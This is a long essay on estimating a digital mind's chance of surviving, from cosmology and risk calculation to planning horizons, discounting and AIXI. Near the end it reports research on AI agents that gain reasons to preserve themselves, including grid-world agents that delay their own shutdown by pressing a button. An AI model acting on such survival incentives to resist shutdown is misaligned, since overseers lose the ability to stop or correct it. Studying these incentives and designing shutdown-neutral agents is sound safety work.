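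| Dark energy | Future of the universe | Endless time? | Endless thought? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Accelerates forever | Yes | No |
| Thins out, with w fixed between −1 and −1/3 | Accelerates forever | Yes | Perhaps, but with finitely many different thoughts |
| Fades away | Expands ever more slowly | Yes | Perhaps, if Dyson's scheme survives the objections |
| Strengthens, with w fixed below −1 | Big Rip | No | No |
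| Becomes negative | Big Crunch | No | Only in omega-point models |

Omega-point models describe a collapsing universe with unlimited memory, energy and computing steps, but finite time. A mind could fit endless thought into that time by taking each step in half the time remaining. It would have to keep working as temperature and density rose without limit, and nobody knows how to build a machine that could.

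How far ahead we can safely estimate a mind's survival from physics depends on which of these futures occurs. Under a cosmological constant, the first process likely to destroy every record is proton decay, which is at least 10^34 years away if the stronger limit holds. A Big Crunch or a Big Rip could come within 10^11 years. Current measurements of dark energy therefore matter when estimating a mind's chance of lasting a trillion years, but hardly affect the estimate for a million years.

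## Putting the estimate together when the physics may be wrong

If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the calculated chance that a digital mind lasts forever is zero. But that figure assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for the chance that it is not. If X is an event and A is the claim that the argument about it is sound, then

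P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. A scientific paper normally supplies only P(X | A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million.

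The correction matters only for extreme probabilities. It raises figures close to zero and lowers figures close to 100%, such as the 99.96% chance that five independent copies had of lasting a billion years. By contrast, it might change 10% only to 10.001%.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be flawed too. In their example, someone who is 90% sure that it is, and that the report's figure should stand, still ends up with a risk of about one in 10 million, which is 100 times the reported figure.

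### When the calculated answer is zero

Published verdicts on endless survival can sound final. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* concludes that an eternal civilisation appears to be "impossible, even in principle". *Universal Limits on Computation* derives a finite total lifetime for any civilisation in an accelerating universe. In the formula, these verdicts mean only that P(X | A) is zero. The first term disappears, which leaves

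P(X) = P(X | not A) × P(not A)

So anyone who accepts the argument should base their whole credence in indefinite survival on the possibility that it fails.

A second argument makes failure less likely if it is independent of the first, but these two are not independent because both rest on work by Krauss and Starkman. They wrote *Universal Limits on Computation*, and *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* bases its verdict on their earlier objections to Dyson's scheme. Krauss and Starkman made those objections on the condition that no "exotic and uncertain strong gravitational effects" intervene, but the verdict omits that condition.

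To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation. They think a one-in-1,000 chance of error in each simple calculation is reasonable, given that hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. The literature on survival also contains errors, such as the copying formula in Sandberg and Armstrong's paper. Models can also be wrong. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7.

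The argument against endless survival could fail at the modelling stage if a mind could get energy from beyond its horizon. Freese and Kinney mention wormholes and universes made in a laboratory as speculative possibilities, and call it hubris to think that people today can foresee every idea later beings will have. They also rule out quantum computing as a way around the argument. Quantum computers could do far more with each unit of energy, but they would reduce the total energy a mind needs only by a constant factor, which cannot make an infinite requirement finite.

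### Two reversals

In 1862 the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated how long the Sun could have been shining, assuming that its heat came from matter falling together under gravity. He divided the available energy by the rate at which the Sun gives it off and got a probable upper limit of 100 million years, according to Scientific American's *The Age of the Earth*. He thought 20 million years more likely and ruled out 500 million, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Kelvin Wenner and the Ages of the Sun and the Earth*. The accepted age of the Earth is now 4.5 billion years.

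The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered yet. Kelvin's model was weak even apart from this omission. Tipler (2012) points out in *Perry, Kelvin, and the age of the sun* that Kelvin assumed without justification that the Sun's density is roughly constant. A Sun with a tiny, very dense core would have released much more energy as it contracted.

Kelvin also used the flow of heat inside the Earth to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. The two methods roughly agreed, but both answers were far too low. Ord and colleagues attribute the error in the heat-flow estimate to radioactive heating, which was also unknown at the time. Agreement between two arguments is therefore weaker evidence than it seems when both rely on the physics of the same period.

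Kelvin did allow for this kind of mistake. He said his forecast for the Sun's future would hold "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation".

The second reversal, unlike the first, made indefinite survival look less likely. When Dyson worked out his scheme for endless thought in 1979, astronomers had no evidence for a cosmological constant, as *Scientific Eschatology* notes, so he had no reason to include one. In 1998 two independent teams found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the cause is a true cosmological constant, Dyson's scheme fails.

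Neither reversal overturned the laws that Kelvin and Dyson relied on. Kelvin was right that the Sun must obey the conservation of energy, but he did not know all the ways it could produce energy. Dyson's calculation still works for the kind of universe he assumed. Both men were wrong about what the universe contains, which is a reason to think a surprise about dark energy is more likely than one about the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

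We can't estimate an error rate from these two cases, because people remember the theories that failed and rarely count the ones that held up. But the cases do show that confident physicists have been wrong in predictions of this kind, about timespans far longer than anyone had observed.

### How much credence to give unknown physics

Few physicists publish their credences in new physics. One who does is the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, gives these:

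| Hypothesis | Credence |
|---|---|
| Laws that favour some whole histories of the universe over others | 25% |
| Gravity that does not obey quantum theory | 25% |
| New physical laws connected with consciousness | 20% |
| Measurements that reveal more than quantum theory allows | 10% |

If these hypotheses were independent, the credence that at least one is true would be about 60%. But Kent thinks some may be connected, and his figures are compatible with anything from 25% to 80%, depending on how much the hypotheses overlap.

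Kent expects many readers to find his numbers too high, and defends them partly by arguing that scientists have always tended to be overconfident in the theories of their day. His colleague Renato Renner has bet him 100 cases of wine to one that nobody will discover the last item in the table by 2040. The bet makes sense for both men only if Renner puts the chance of that discovery below about 1% and Kent puts it above that.

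New physics would not necessarily let a mind last forever, and most of Kent's hypotheses have no obvious bearing on survival. Whether dark energy is constant matters much more, and there are data on it. In *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, Lahav and Shah (2026) equate a 3.2σ result with odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of dark energy that changes over time. The evidence is at about that level after the supernova recalibration. Someone who started with even odds would then be 83% confident that dark energy changes, and someone who started at 10% would be 36% confident.

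The dispute over the earlier, stronger result illustrates Ord and colleagues' point. The astronomers who reported it put the chance of a fluke at one in 50,000. The cosmologist George Efstathiou told Schilling that he was even more confident that their interpretation was wrong. Their figure covers bad luck in the data but not a mistake in the analysis, and the recalibration did weaken the result. But Efstathiou could be mistaken too, and his remark, taken literally, implies that the chance of this is less than one in 50,000.

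An estimate of the chance that physics permits indefinite survival might then start with 40% credence that the argument from a cosmological constant fails, slightly above the 36%. If it fails, indefinite survival still requires three things. The universe must keep expanding instead of collapsing or tearing itself apart, no slow decay can destroy all matter, and a mind must be able to maintain itself on finite resources. If each has an even chance, given the ones before it, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. The three even chances are guesses, and nobody has data that would settle them.

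### Physics could also be less favourable than it looks

Known physics gives almost no reason to expect a mind to be lost within a million years, so over that span a mistake in the physics could only lower its chance of survival. The Earth's history suggests that the risk from natural hazards is small. Since the planet has lasted 4.5 billion years, Laplace's rule puts the chance that a natural hazard with a constant rate destroys it in the next million years at about 0.02%.

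This reassurance doesn't extend to dangers that people create. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists asked whether it could produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth, including every archive on it. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. Even if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

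The collider had run for five years when two researchers noticed that its safety case used the Earth's survival as evidence without accounting for the fact that nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate, less than one in a trillion a year, was even lower than the original. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference on global catastrophes spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, but no argument is reliable enough to justify a credence that low.

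Over billions of years, a change in dark energy could also reduce the chance of survival. In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) explain the recent observations with a very light particle, an axion, combined with a negative cosmological constant. In their best-fitting version, the universe stops expanding in about 11 billion years, at 1.7 times its present size, and collapses completely in about 20 billion. The data also allow a wide range of other values, and they focused on a negative constant partly because of the 4.2σ result that later corrections weakened.

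Lahav and Shah describe a much gentler future based on similar observations. If dark energy changes according to the standard formula, with values close to the measured ones, matter dominates the universe again in about six billion years. The universe then expands forever at a rate that falls towards zero, which would remove the minimum temperature that makes Dyson's scheme fail. Evidence against a cosmological constant could therefore count for or against endless survival, because one model that fits the data allows it and another has the universe ending in 20 billion years.

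### Three ways to treat theories nobody has written down

One approach is to reserve a small credence for "none of the above". Particle physicists can do this formally. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) weighs two well-known ideas for extending the current theory of particles. For each piece of evidence that these ideas could explain, the paper adds the hypothesis that some other theory explains that evidence. Without this addition, the evidence would count only in favor of the known ideas.

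The same method keeps the credence that physics permits indefinite survival above zero. This follows Cromwell's rule, which is to never give zero credence to anything logically possible. Bayes' rule updates a credence by multiplying it, so a credence of zero stays at zero whatever anyone discovers. An astronomer who gave zero credence to accelerating expansion in 1997 could not consistently have been persuaded by the evidence for it in 1998.

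Cromwell's rule doesn't specify how large the credence should be, so 10^−100 satisfies it as well as 5% does. It also can't apply to every exact value of a continuous quantity, such as a rate of loss. *Thou shalt not take sides* (2015) argues that people with limited time should treat very unlikely hypotheses as if they had been disproved. That is sensible when little depends on the answer, but a keeper who drops a hypothesis to save time should record it as neglected, because someone else may later multiply its zero probability by something very large.

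The greater weakness of "none of the above" is that an unwritten theory makes no predictions. A keeper who gives it a 10% probability still has to estimate the chance of survival if it were true, and has nothing to base that estimate on.

Unlike a single figure, a range of credences can cover both Kent's and Renner's views and show how much the conclusion depends on their disagreement. But the ends of the range are as much guesses as a single figure would be. The range also widens quickly when an estimate multiplies several uncertain inputs, until it may be too wide to guide a decision.

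The third option is to give no number. *Embracing undecidability* (2020) supports this by observing that a physical theory makes no probabilistic predictions without further assumptions, for example about experimental errors and starting conditions, and that changing those assumptions changes the predictions. Nobody can list every theory and calculate how well each one fits. Comparisons between specific sets of assumptions can still be very precise, so a keeper who gives no overall number could still calculate the chance of survival given that dark energy is constant, or given that it fades.

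Declining to give a number avoids inventing one, but a keeper who has to make decisions will still act as if some number were right. Often the keeper will treat the risk from unknown physics as zero, because people tend to leave out what they can't quantify. For the next century, the choice of method hardly matters, since unknown physics adds so little to the risk. For indefinite survival, a range seems best, provided it comes with the assumptions behind each end.

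### A worked estimate

Suppose a digital mind has copies at five sites. It survives as long as someone can still run at least one complete record of it, assuming that running the record continues the same individual. All the inputs below are assumptions chosen to show the method.

In the earlier example, hardware faults, failed handovers between keepers and deliberate deletion gave a combined risk of 2.1% a year. Suppose the keeper has 50% credence in that rate, 25% in 0.5% and 25% in 8%, and that the true rate stays constant. Averaging the three survival curves, weighted by these credences, gives a 75% chance of lasting ten years and a 21% chance of lasting a century. Including a one-in-six chance per century that a catastrophe ends all the keepers lowers these to 74% and 18%.

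At any of these rates, the mind has almost no chance of lasting a million years. Even at 0.5% a year, the chance has more than 2,000 zeros after the decimal point. The mind could therefore last that long only if civilisation becomes safe enough to last a million years, the mind is among the things it keeps, and nobody has lost the mind before civilisation becomes safe. With central inputs of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 for these conditions, the chance is 0.9%. This estimate leaves out physics because it makes so little difference over this span.

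**For ever.** Let F mean that physics permits indefinite survival. Let R mean that civilisation's risks become summable and that it survives the ones that remain. Let K mean that this civilisation keeps the mind permanently, and B that the mind is not lost before the safe period begins. Then

P(for ever) = P(F) × P(R | F) × P(K | F, R) × P(B | F, R, K)

With central inputs, this is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003, or three in 10,000. The input for civilisation is lower than the 0.3 used for a million years because summable risk is a stricter requirement.

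| Date | Low inputs | Central inputs | High inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 43% | 74% | 93% |
| 100 years | 0.02% | 18% | 50% |
| A million years | 0.005% | 0.9% | 21% |
| For ever | 2 in 100 million | 3 in 10,000 | 5% |

For the first two dates, the low column uses the 8% rate alone and the high column uses the 0.5% rate alone. For a million years, the low inputs are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.1, and the high inputs are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7.

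The last input, the chance that the mind is not lost too early, is the easiest to connect with evidence. Under the keeper's three rates, the mind has a 70% chance of surviving 13 years of ordinary risks, a 30% chance of surviving about 70 years and a 10% chance of surviving about 200. Using 0.3 as the central figure therefore means assuming either that a safe society arrives within a lifetime or that the mind finds better keepers.

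The next table shows the inputs for indefinite survival, and how the central answer changes when only one of them moves.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Answer if only this is low | Answer if only this is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics permits it | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 in a million | 18 in 10,000 |
| Civilisation reaches summable risk | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 in 100,000 | 7.5 in 10,000 |
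| The mind is kept | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 in 100,000 | 15 in 10,000 |
| It is not lost before then | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 |

Physics changes the estimate most, by a factor of 300 between its low and high values. Most of that range is on the pessimistic side, because the low value is a fiftieth of the central one and the high value is six times the central one. The chance that a safe civilisation keeps the mind comes next, with a factor of 50, and people can influence that chance.

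The lowest answer, two in 100 million, is the product of four low inputs and is extreme enough for Ord and colleagues' formula to apply. A pessimist who admits a 1% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the central estimate is right should have a credence in indefinite survival of about three in a million, which is 150 times higher. The lowest answer shows what the four inputs imply, but hardly anyone should adopt it as their own credence.

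The central answer can be far too low for someone who is unsure which set of inputs is right. Someone with 80% credence in the central set, 10% in the low set and 10% in the high set should put the chance of indefinite survival at about 0.55%, which is 18 times the central answer. Almost all of that 0.55% comes from the high set. If the reasons for a high or low value of one input tend to apply to the others, multiplying the average inputs gives an answer that is too low.

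### Errors to check for

**Treating linked risks as independent** is a mistake. The 0.1 for keeping the mind has to be the probability that it is kept, given that civilisation has become safe. If the societies that become safe tend to be those that look after their archives, the right figure might be 0.4, which would quadruple the answer. If societies become safe by banning old minds with values of their own, it might be 0.01. The opposite mistake is to count one disaster twice. A war that ends civilisation already lowers the second input, so it should not lower the fourth as well.

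The keeper's three rates average about 3.2% a year. Using that average would put the chance of lasting a century at 3% instead of 18%.

The favourable odds in *AGI and Lock-in* for a society that stays stable for a trillion years are not a suitable second input, because they concern only what is feasible and a trillion years is not for ever. In the central estimate, survival for a million years is 30 times more likely than survival for ever, and most of that gap comes from physics that has no effect over a million years.

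Multiplying the four high inputs gives 0.0525, but the last two digits are meaningless because the first input could be wrong by a factor of ten. For survival over ten years, these inputs justify nothing more precise than "about three in four". For indefinite survival, the keeper should report the range from two in 100 million to 5% along with the central figure, and list the four assumptions so that a reader who disagrees with one can replace it.

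## Planning with a finite horizon

Planning for a digital mind requires comparing benefits that arrive at different dates, and the mind may be lost before the later ones arrive. If a benefit at time t is worth r(t) to a mind that still exists, its expected value today is S(t) × r(t), where S(t) is the probability that the mind survives to time t. The expected value of a plan is the sum of these terms over all future dates.

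With a constant hazard h, the weight on step t is (1 − h)ᵗ, the same as when future rewards are discounted by a factor of 1 − h per step. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) notes that constant discounting can be justified by assuming that an agent has the same chance of dying at every step and does not care what happens afterwards. Fedus and colleagues show that a hazard and the matching discount give every plan the same value. A planner should therefore use one or the other. If a model already includes a 1% annual risk of loss, also discounting by 1% a year for that risk counts it twice, which cuts the weight after a century from 37% to 13%.

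### How far ahead a plan needs to look

Suppose the hazard is 1% per step and each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. A plan can then be worth at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The share of this total that comes after the first n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 1% when n is about 458. A planner who ignores all later steps loses at most about 1 out of a possible 100.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines the effective horizon as the number of steps needed to cover a chosen share of the remaining weight, such as 99%. If the hazard is known and constant, the effective horizon is the same at every age. If the hazard is uncertain, the effective horizon can be far longer or may not exist. The average annual risk is 1% in each row of this table.

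| Belief about the annual risk | Years that carry 90% of the weight | Years that carry 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1% | 229 | 458 |
| Gamma prior, α = 2 | 1,800 | 19,800 |
| Sozou's prior | No such date | No such date |

Sozou's prior gives the survival curve 1/(1 + kt), whose sum over all future years is infinite. With k at 1%, the first 458 years have a total weight of about 172, and the years from then until year 10,000 add another 290. The weight beyond any cut-off is still infinite, so a planner who wants a finite horizon needs a further assumption, such as a minimum hazard above zero or rewards that shrink over time.

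The keeper's credences in the worked estimate give an effective horizon of about 830 years, even though the mind has only about a one-in-five chance of lasting a century. The lowest of the three rates makes the horizon this long, and the average rate would give only about 140 years.

Ending a plan early can leave out only a small share of the possible value and still leave out everything a particular mind could gain. Suppose nothing a mind does will bring a reward before year 500, but one choice today would bring a reward of 1 in every year after that. With a 1% annual hazard, that choice is worth 0.66 out of a possible 100. A plan that ends at year 458 leaves out less than 1% of the possible value, but that includes the entire benefit of the choice.

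### When to stop improving something

Planners can limit how far ahead they look in several ways. With a fixed end date, a planner counts every step up to that date and none after it. With a moving horizon, it always looks the same number of steps ahead. An effective horizon comes from the survival curve, which gives distant steps less weight before a cut-off removes them.

A simple problem shows how much the choice matters. An agent is improving a piece of work that it can hand in only once. If it stops after k steps, its reward is 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 after two steps, 0.9 after ten, and always less than 1. Lattimore and Hutter use a problem with the same rewards to compare ways of discounting.

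One more step always increases the reward slightly, so an agent with no discount and no end date never stops and ends up with nothing. An agent with a fixed end date stops on that date. If the date is step 1,000, the reward is 0.999, but with a 1% hazard per step the agent has only a 0.004% chance of getting that far.

If the agent now has a moving horizon of two steps, with equal weight on both, it never stops. At step 5 it can stop for 0.8 or plan to stop at step 6 for 0.83, so it waits. At step 6 it waits again, because stopping at step 7 would yield even more. It always intends to stop at the next step. A longer window doesn't help, because stopping at the last step in the window always yields the most.

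An agent that includes the 1% hazard chooses k to maximise

0.99ᵏ × (1 − 1/k)

Waiting from step k to step k + 1 multiplies the payoff by k²/(k² − 1) and the chance of surviving to collect it by 0.99. At k = 10 the product of these two factors is (100/99) × 0.99 = 1, so steps 10 and 11 tie as the best times to stop. Waiting is worth the risk only before step 10. For any small hazard h, the best time to stop is close to 1/√h.

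| Hazard per step | Best step to stop | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 or 11 | 0.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 or 101 | 0.98 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 or 1,001 | 0.998 |
| 0 | Never | 0 |

The expected payoff rises towards 1 as the hazard falls towards zero, but it is 0 when the hazard is exactly zero. A mind that is certain it will live forever sees no disadvantage in waiting, so it can do worse than one that expects to be lost eventually.

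Including the hazard also fixes the moving-horizon problem in this example. An agent that looks only two steps ahead but multiplies the later payoff by 0.99 stops at step 10 or 11, as does the agent that considers the whole future. Without that factor, the agent failed because it treated delay as being without risk, and looking further ahead would not have corrected that.

### Immortal agents are lazy

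In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, discusses how far ahead it should look. A fixed lifetime would settle the question, but he points out that people rarely know in advance how long they will run an agent, because that depends partly on how well it performs. Discounting future rewards by a constant factor makes their infinite sum finite, but it introduces a time scale that someone has to choose. An earlier paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, calls discounting "no real solution" for that reason.

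Removing the limit altogether can be worse. Under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", Hutter describes an agent that can earn l days of holiday by working for √l consecutive days. Only the holidays bring any reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the agent does best to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. If its life has no end, it can always earn a longer holiday by working one more day, so it works forever and gets no reward. It is "lazy" in the sense that it keeps putting off its reward. If it had instead alternated two days of work with four days off, it would have been rewarded on two days out of three.

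Judging plans by their average reward over infinite time does not solve this problem in general. Changing any finite number of rewards leaves that average the same, so a plan that wastes the first million years can score as well as one that does not.

Hutter also considers a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age, and remarks that people seldom plan ahead for much longer than they have already lived. Uncertainty about the hazard can produce the same pattern. Under the gamma prior with α = 2, a new mind needs to look 19,800 years ahead to cover 99% of the weight. After surviving for 200 years, it has reason to think its hazard is lower, so the figure doubles to 39,600.

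A growing horizon makes learning harder, however. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter study agents that must learn how their environment works. With constant discounting, they construct an agent whose average performance eventually matches the best possible in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, although no computer could run the agent. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), which make the horizon grow in proportion to age, they prove that no agent can do this. Some environments give a large reward only after a very long run of the same action, and an agent would have to keep spending a substantial share of its life on experiments to find out whether it is in one of them.

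### Plans that an agent will keep

An agent that keeps postponing is inconsistent over time, meaning that it makes a plan and later abandons it without having learned anything new. Lattimore and Hutter prove a simple test for which agents avoid this. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent of age k puts on a reward at time t. The agent is consistent in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive constant α such that

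d(k, t) = α × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

The agent's later weights must be its original weights multiplied by a single number. This multiplies every plan's score by the same number, so the best plan stays the best.

A fixed end date passes this test because the weights never change, but a moving horizon fails it because a distant step has no weight until it falls within the horizon and full weight afterwards. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weights depend only on the delay between now and the reward, discounting at a constant rate is the only rule that passes.

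An agent can use Sozou's curve consistently by updating its hazard estimate with Bayes' rule. After it survives to time u, its probability of surviving to a later time t is S(t)/S(u). That is the original weight multiplied by 1/S(u), so the agent passes the test whatever the shape of S. An agent that restarts the curve 1/(1 + kt) each day fails because it ignores its survival as evidence about the hazard.

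Suppose a mind can take a benefit worth 100 in year 50 or wait for one worth 108 in year 60, and k is 1%. At the start, the benefits are worth 66.7 and 67.5, so the mind plans to wait. In year 50, an agent that restarts its curve values the later benefit at 108/1.1, or 98.2, and takes the 100 instead. An agent that updates on having survived 50 years has lowered its estimated hazard from 1% to 0.67% a year, so it values the later benefit at 101.25 and waits as planned.

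A consistent agent can still respond to other evidence. Its plan can include different actions for a year with no failures and for a year in which half its drives break. The agent keeps to the plan by taking the actions that match what it observes.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues tested this with simulated agents in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017). At each step, an agent could take an immediate reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000 that took six steps to reach. One agent, which restarted its hyperbolic discount curve at every step, always planned to take the small reward once more and then start on the large one. It changed its plan each time and earned only 792 over 200 steps, while a patient agent earned 33,000. None of the agents with constant discounting were inconsistent in this way. The exact settings deserve some caution,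 because the paper reports that hyperbolic agents with steeper discounting were more patient, which is the reverse of what its formula implies.

An agent that knows it is inconsistent can account for its future choices. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker who always means to quit later but never does. A more sophisticated smoker would predict this and look for a plan that no future self would want to abandon. Lattimore and Hutter treat the problem as a game between an agent's present and future selves and prove that such a plan exists under fairly general conditions.

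There may be more than one such plan, though. In Lattimore and Hutter's version of the stopping problem, where the payoffs start at 1/2 and 2/3, the agent with a two-step horizon has two. In one it is willing to stop at every odd step, and in the other at every even step. Each self stops only if it expects the next one to carry on. Either plan is better than never stopping, but the agent needs some way to choose between them. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use consistent weights from the start.

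### When the first step does not depend on the end date

A planner who doesn't know how long a mind will last may still know the best action to take today. Hutter calls an environment "farsighted" if the best current action stops changing once the end date is far enough away. A planner can check for this by planning to year 100, then 200, then 400, and comparing the first steps. If they match, that is some evidence that the environment is farsighted, but a later end date could still change the first step.

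With discounting, the keeper can sometimes rule this out. Suppose again that the hazard is 1% and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The steps after step n can add at most 100 × 0.99ⁿ to the value of any plan. If the best first action leads every alternative by more than this amount over the first n steps, later steps cannot change which action is best. An action with a lead of 5 will stay ahead once the calculation covers 299 steps. If two actions are too close to separate after 458 steps, the keeper can choose either, because a wrong choice lowers the plan's value by at most about 2 out of a possible 100.

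Without discounting, the best first step may keep changing as the planning horizon gets longer. Suppose a mind's projects each take two years and pay equally well. It can also take a one-year job that pays less, but only in its first year. It should take the job if it has an odd number of years left, because otherwise it would waste a year, and skip the job if the number is even, because projects can then fill all the time. Each extra year of life therefore reverses the best first step, however distant the end date.

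Even if the best first step stays the same as the horizon grows, an agent can go wrong by repeating it. In Hutter's holiday example, an agent with a long life should start by working, however long that life is. But if the agent applies this advice every day, always assuming that the end is far away, it will work forever and never rest. The advice is sound for a mind with a distant but fixed end date, and it fails here because the agent keeps moving that date. Hutter suspects that letting the horizon grow without limit gives sensible behaviour in environments where early actions do not have such long-lasting effects, but he has no proof.

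### Planning again and valuing what remains

A keeper can make a plan, carry out its first step, and then plan again using what it has learned. Because the horizon moves forward with each new plan, this could lead to endless postponement. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent whose weights change only slightly from one step to the next loses little compared with its original plan. If the weights inside the window follow a constant 1% hazard, their bound implies that an agent planning 458 steps ahead at every step loses at most about 1% of the possible value.

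A shorter window needs an estimate of what the mind is worth when the window ends. With a 1% hazard, a 100-step plan leaves out 37% of the weight. If the keeper treats everything after step 100 as worthless, the plan will run down the mind's resources as the end approaches. Suppose the mind gains 1 unit per step, and a repair at step 100 that uses 5 units would save it from certain loss. A plan that ends there omits the repair, even though a mind that survives can expect to gain about 100 more units, roughly twenty times what the repair uses.

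The keeper should therefore add a final term to the plan, equal to S(100) times the value of a surviving mind in the condition the plan leaves it in. Nobody will know that value exactly, so the keeper can run the calculation with a low and a high estimate. If both give the same first step, the keeper can act on it. If the first steps differ, a longer window will reduce the effect of the final term. After acting, the keeper updates the hazard and repeats the process.

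This method needs a finite value for the final term. Under Sozou's curve, a mind whose yearly reward never shrinks has an infinite expected value at every cut-off, so extending the window doesn't help. The keeper has to justify a minimum hazard or a limit on total reward before planning.

### Two traps in the value of survival

Some formulas for a plan's value contain assumptions about death that are easy to miss. AIXI provides two examples, which both arise because the probabilities in its forecasts can sum to less than one. Researchers often treat the missing probability as a chance of death.

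*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines a definition of value that multiplies all the rewards up to some date by the probability of the whole history up to that date, then moves the date towards infinity. The calculation therefore excludes any history that ends, including the rewards the agent received before the end. In the paper's words, the definition "conditions on surviving forever".

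They illustrate this with a choice between two actions. One gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other gives a reward of 0.01, and the environment continues forever without any further reward. The agent chooses the 0.01, because under this definition the reward of 1 has no value. With a constant hazard, the chance of surviving forever is zero, so every plan has a value of zero and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

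Multiplying each reward r(t) by S(t), the probability that the mind survives to time t, accounts for the chance that the mind is lost before the reward arrives. It is a mistake for a keeper to compare plans only in scenarios where the mind is never lost, because that leaves out almost everything a mind with a short expected life could enjoy.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with missing probability behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0 (Theorem 5). This value affects the agent's choices even if nobody specified it. An agent that knows how its environment works avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and some action offers a positive value (Theorem 7), but it seeks death whenever it can if its rewards are all negative (Theorem 8).

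Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but when the agent can die, it can change whether the agent prefers to survive. Suppose a mind with a 1% hazard per step receives a reward of 0.6 each step, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its life is worth 60, and being lost at once is worth 0. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that the scale runs from −1 to 0, each step brings −0.4 and the same life is worth −40. Being lost at once is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers that to living. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this effect to make an agent shut itself down if it became too capable, but they warn that a suicidal agent would pose other dangers.

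Designers can avoid the reversal by treating death as a state with its own reward and shifting that reward along with all the others. A keeper that multiplies welfare by S(t) also gives loss a value of zero, so zero on the welfare scale has to mean a life no better or worse than not existing. If a keeper scores welfare from 0 to 10 and thinks a life at 3 is neutral, it should subtract 3 from every score. Otherwise the plan will count extra years at a score of 2 as a benefit.

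Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to read the missing probability as total ignorance about what happens next as it is to read it as death. They calculate values with methods designed for imprecise probabilities, and show that the definition that weights each reward separately is a special case. The difference matters to a keeper when a forecast ends, because a model that covers only the next 50 years does not predict that the mind will be lost in year 51.

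### Agents that do not care how long they run

All of these methods can give an agent a reason to protect its own existence, since it collects rewards only while it exists. Some researchers want to remove that reason so that AI agents will not resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal, developed by Cullen and colleagues, for agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent would try to do well in however many steps it gets, but would not prefer a long run to a short one. Cullen and colleagues train agents in simple grid worlds, where an agent can delay its shutdown by pressing a button, and use a reward scheme designed to make it equally likely to choose each available length. The main difficulty is that an agent that chooses at random between a short run and a long one will still delay its shutdown about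 half the time. It would also have no reason of its own to pay for backups, so the survival of a digital mind built this way would depend entirely on whoever maintains it.

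## When a small chance of infinite life outweighs everything else

Suppose that every year of a digital mind's life has the same positive value. If the mind has a probability p of lasting forever, its chance S(t) of surviving to time t never falls below p, so it can expect at least p × T years of life by date T. This number grows without limit as T does. Any positive chance of lasting forever therefore has infinite expected value.

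If an infinite life has infinite value, a 90% chance of lasting forever and a one-in-a-million chance have the same expected value, and both beat any finite life. The worked estimate's central figure of three in 10,000 is also worth as much as certainty, so a keeper who compares plans by expected value has no reason to improve the archive. Under Sozou's curve, even a mind with no chance of lasting forever has the same infinite expected value.

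### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning to argue for believing in God. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, sets the argument out in modern terms. Someone gives a positive probability p to God's existence. Believing brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has a finite value. If f is the value of believing in a God who does not exist, the expected value of believing is

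∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞

The expected value of not believing is finite, so Pascal concludes that a rational person should believe.

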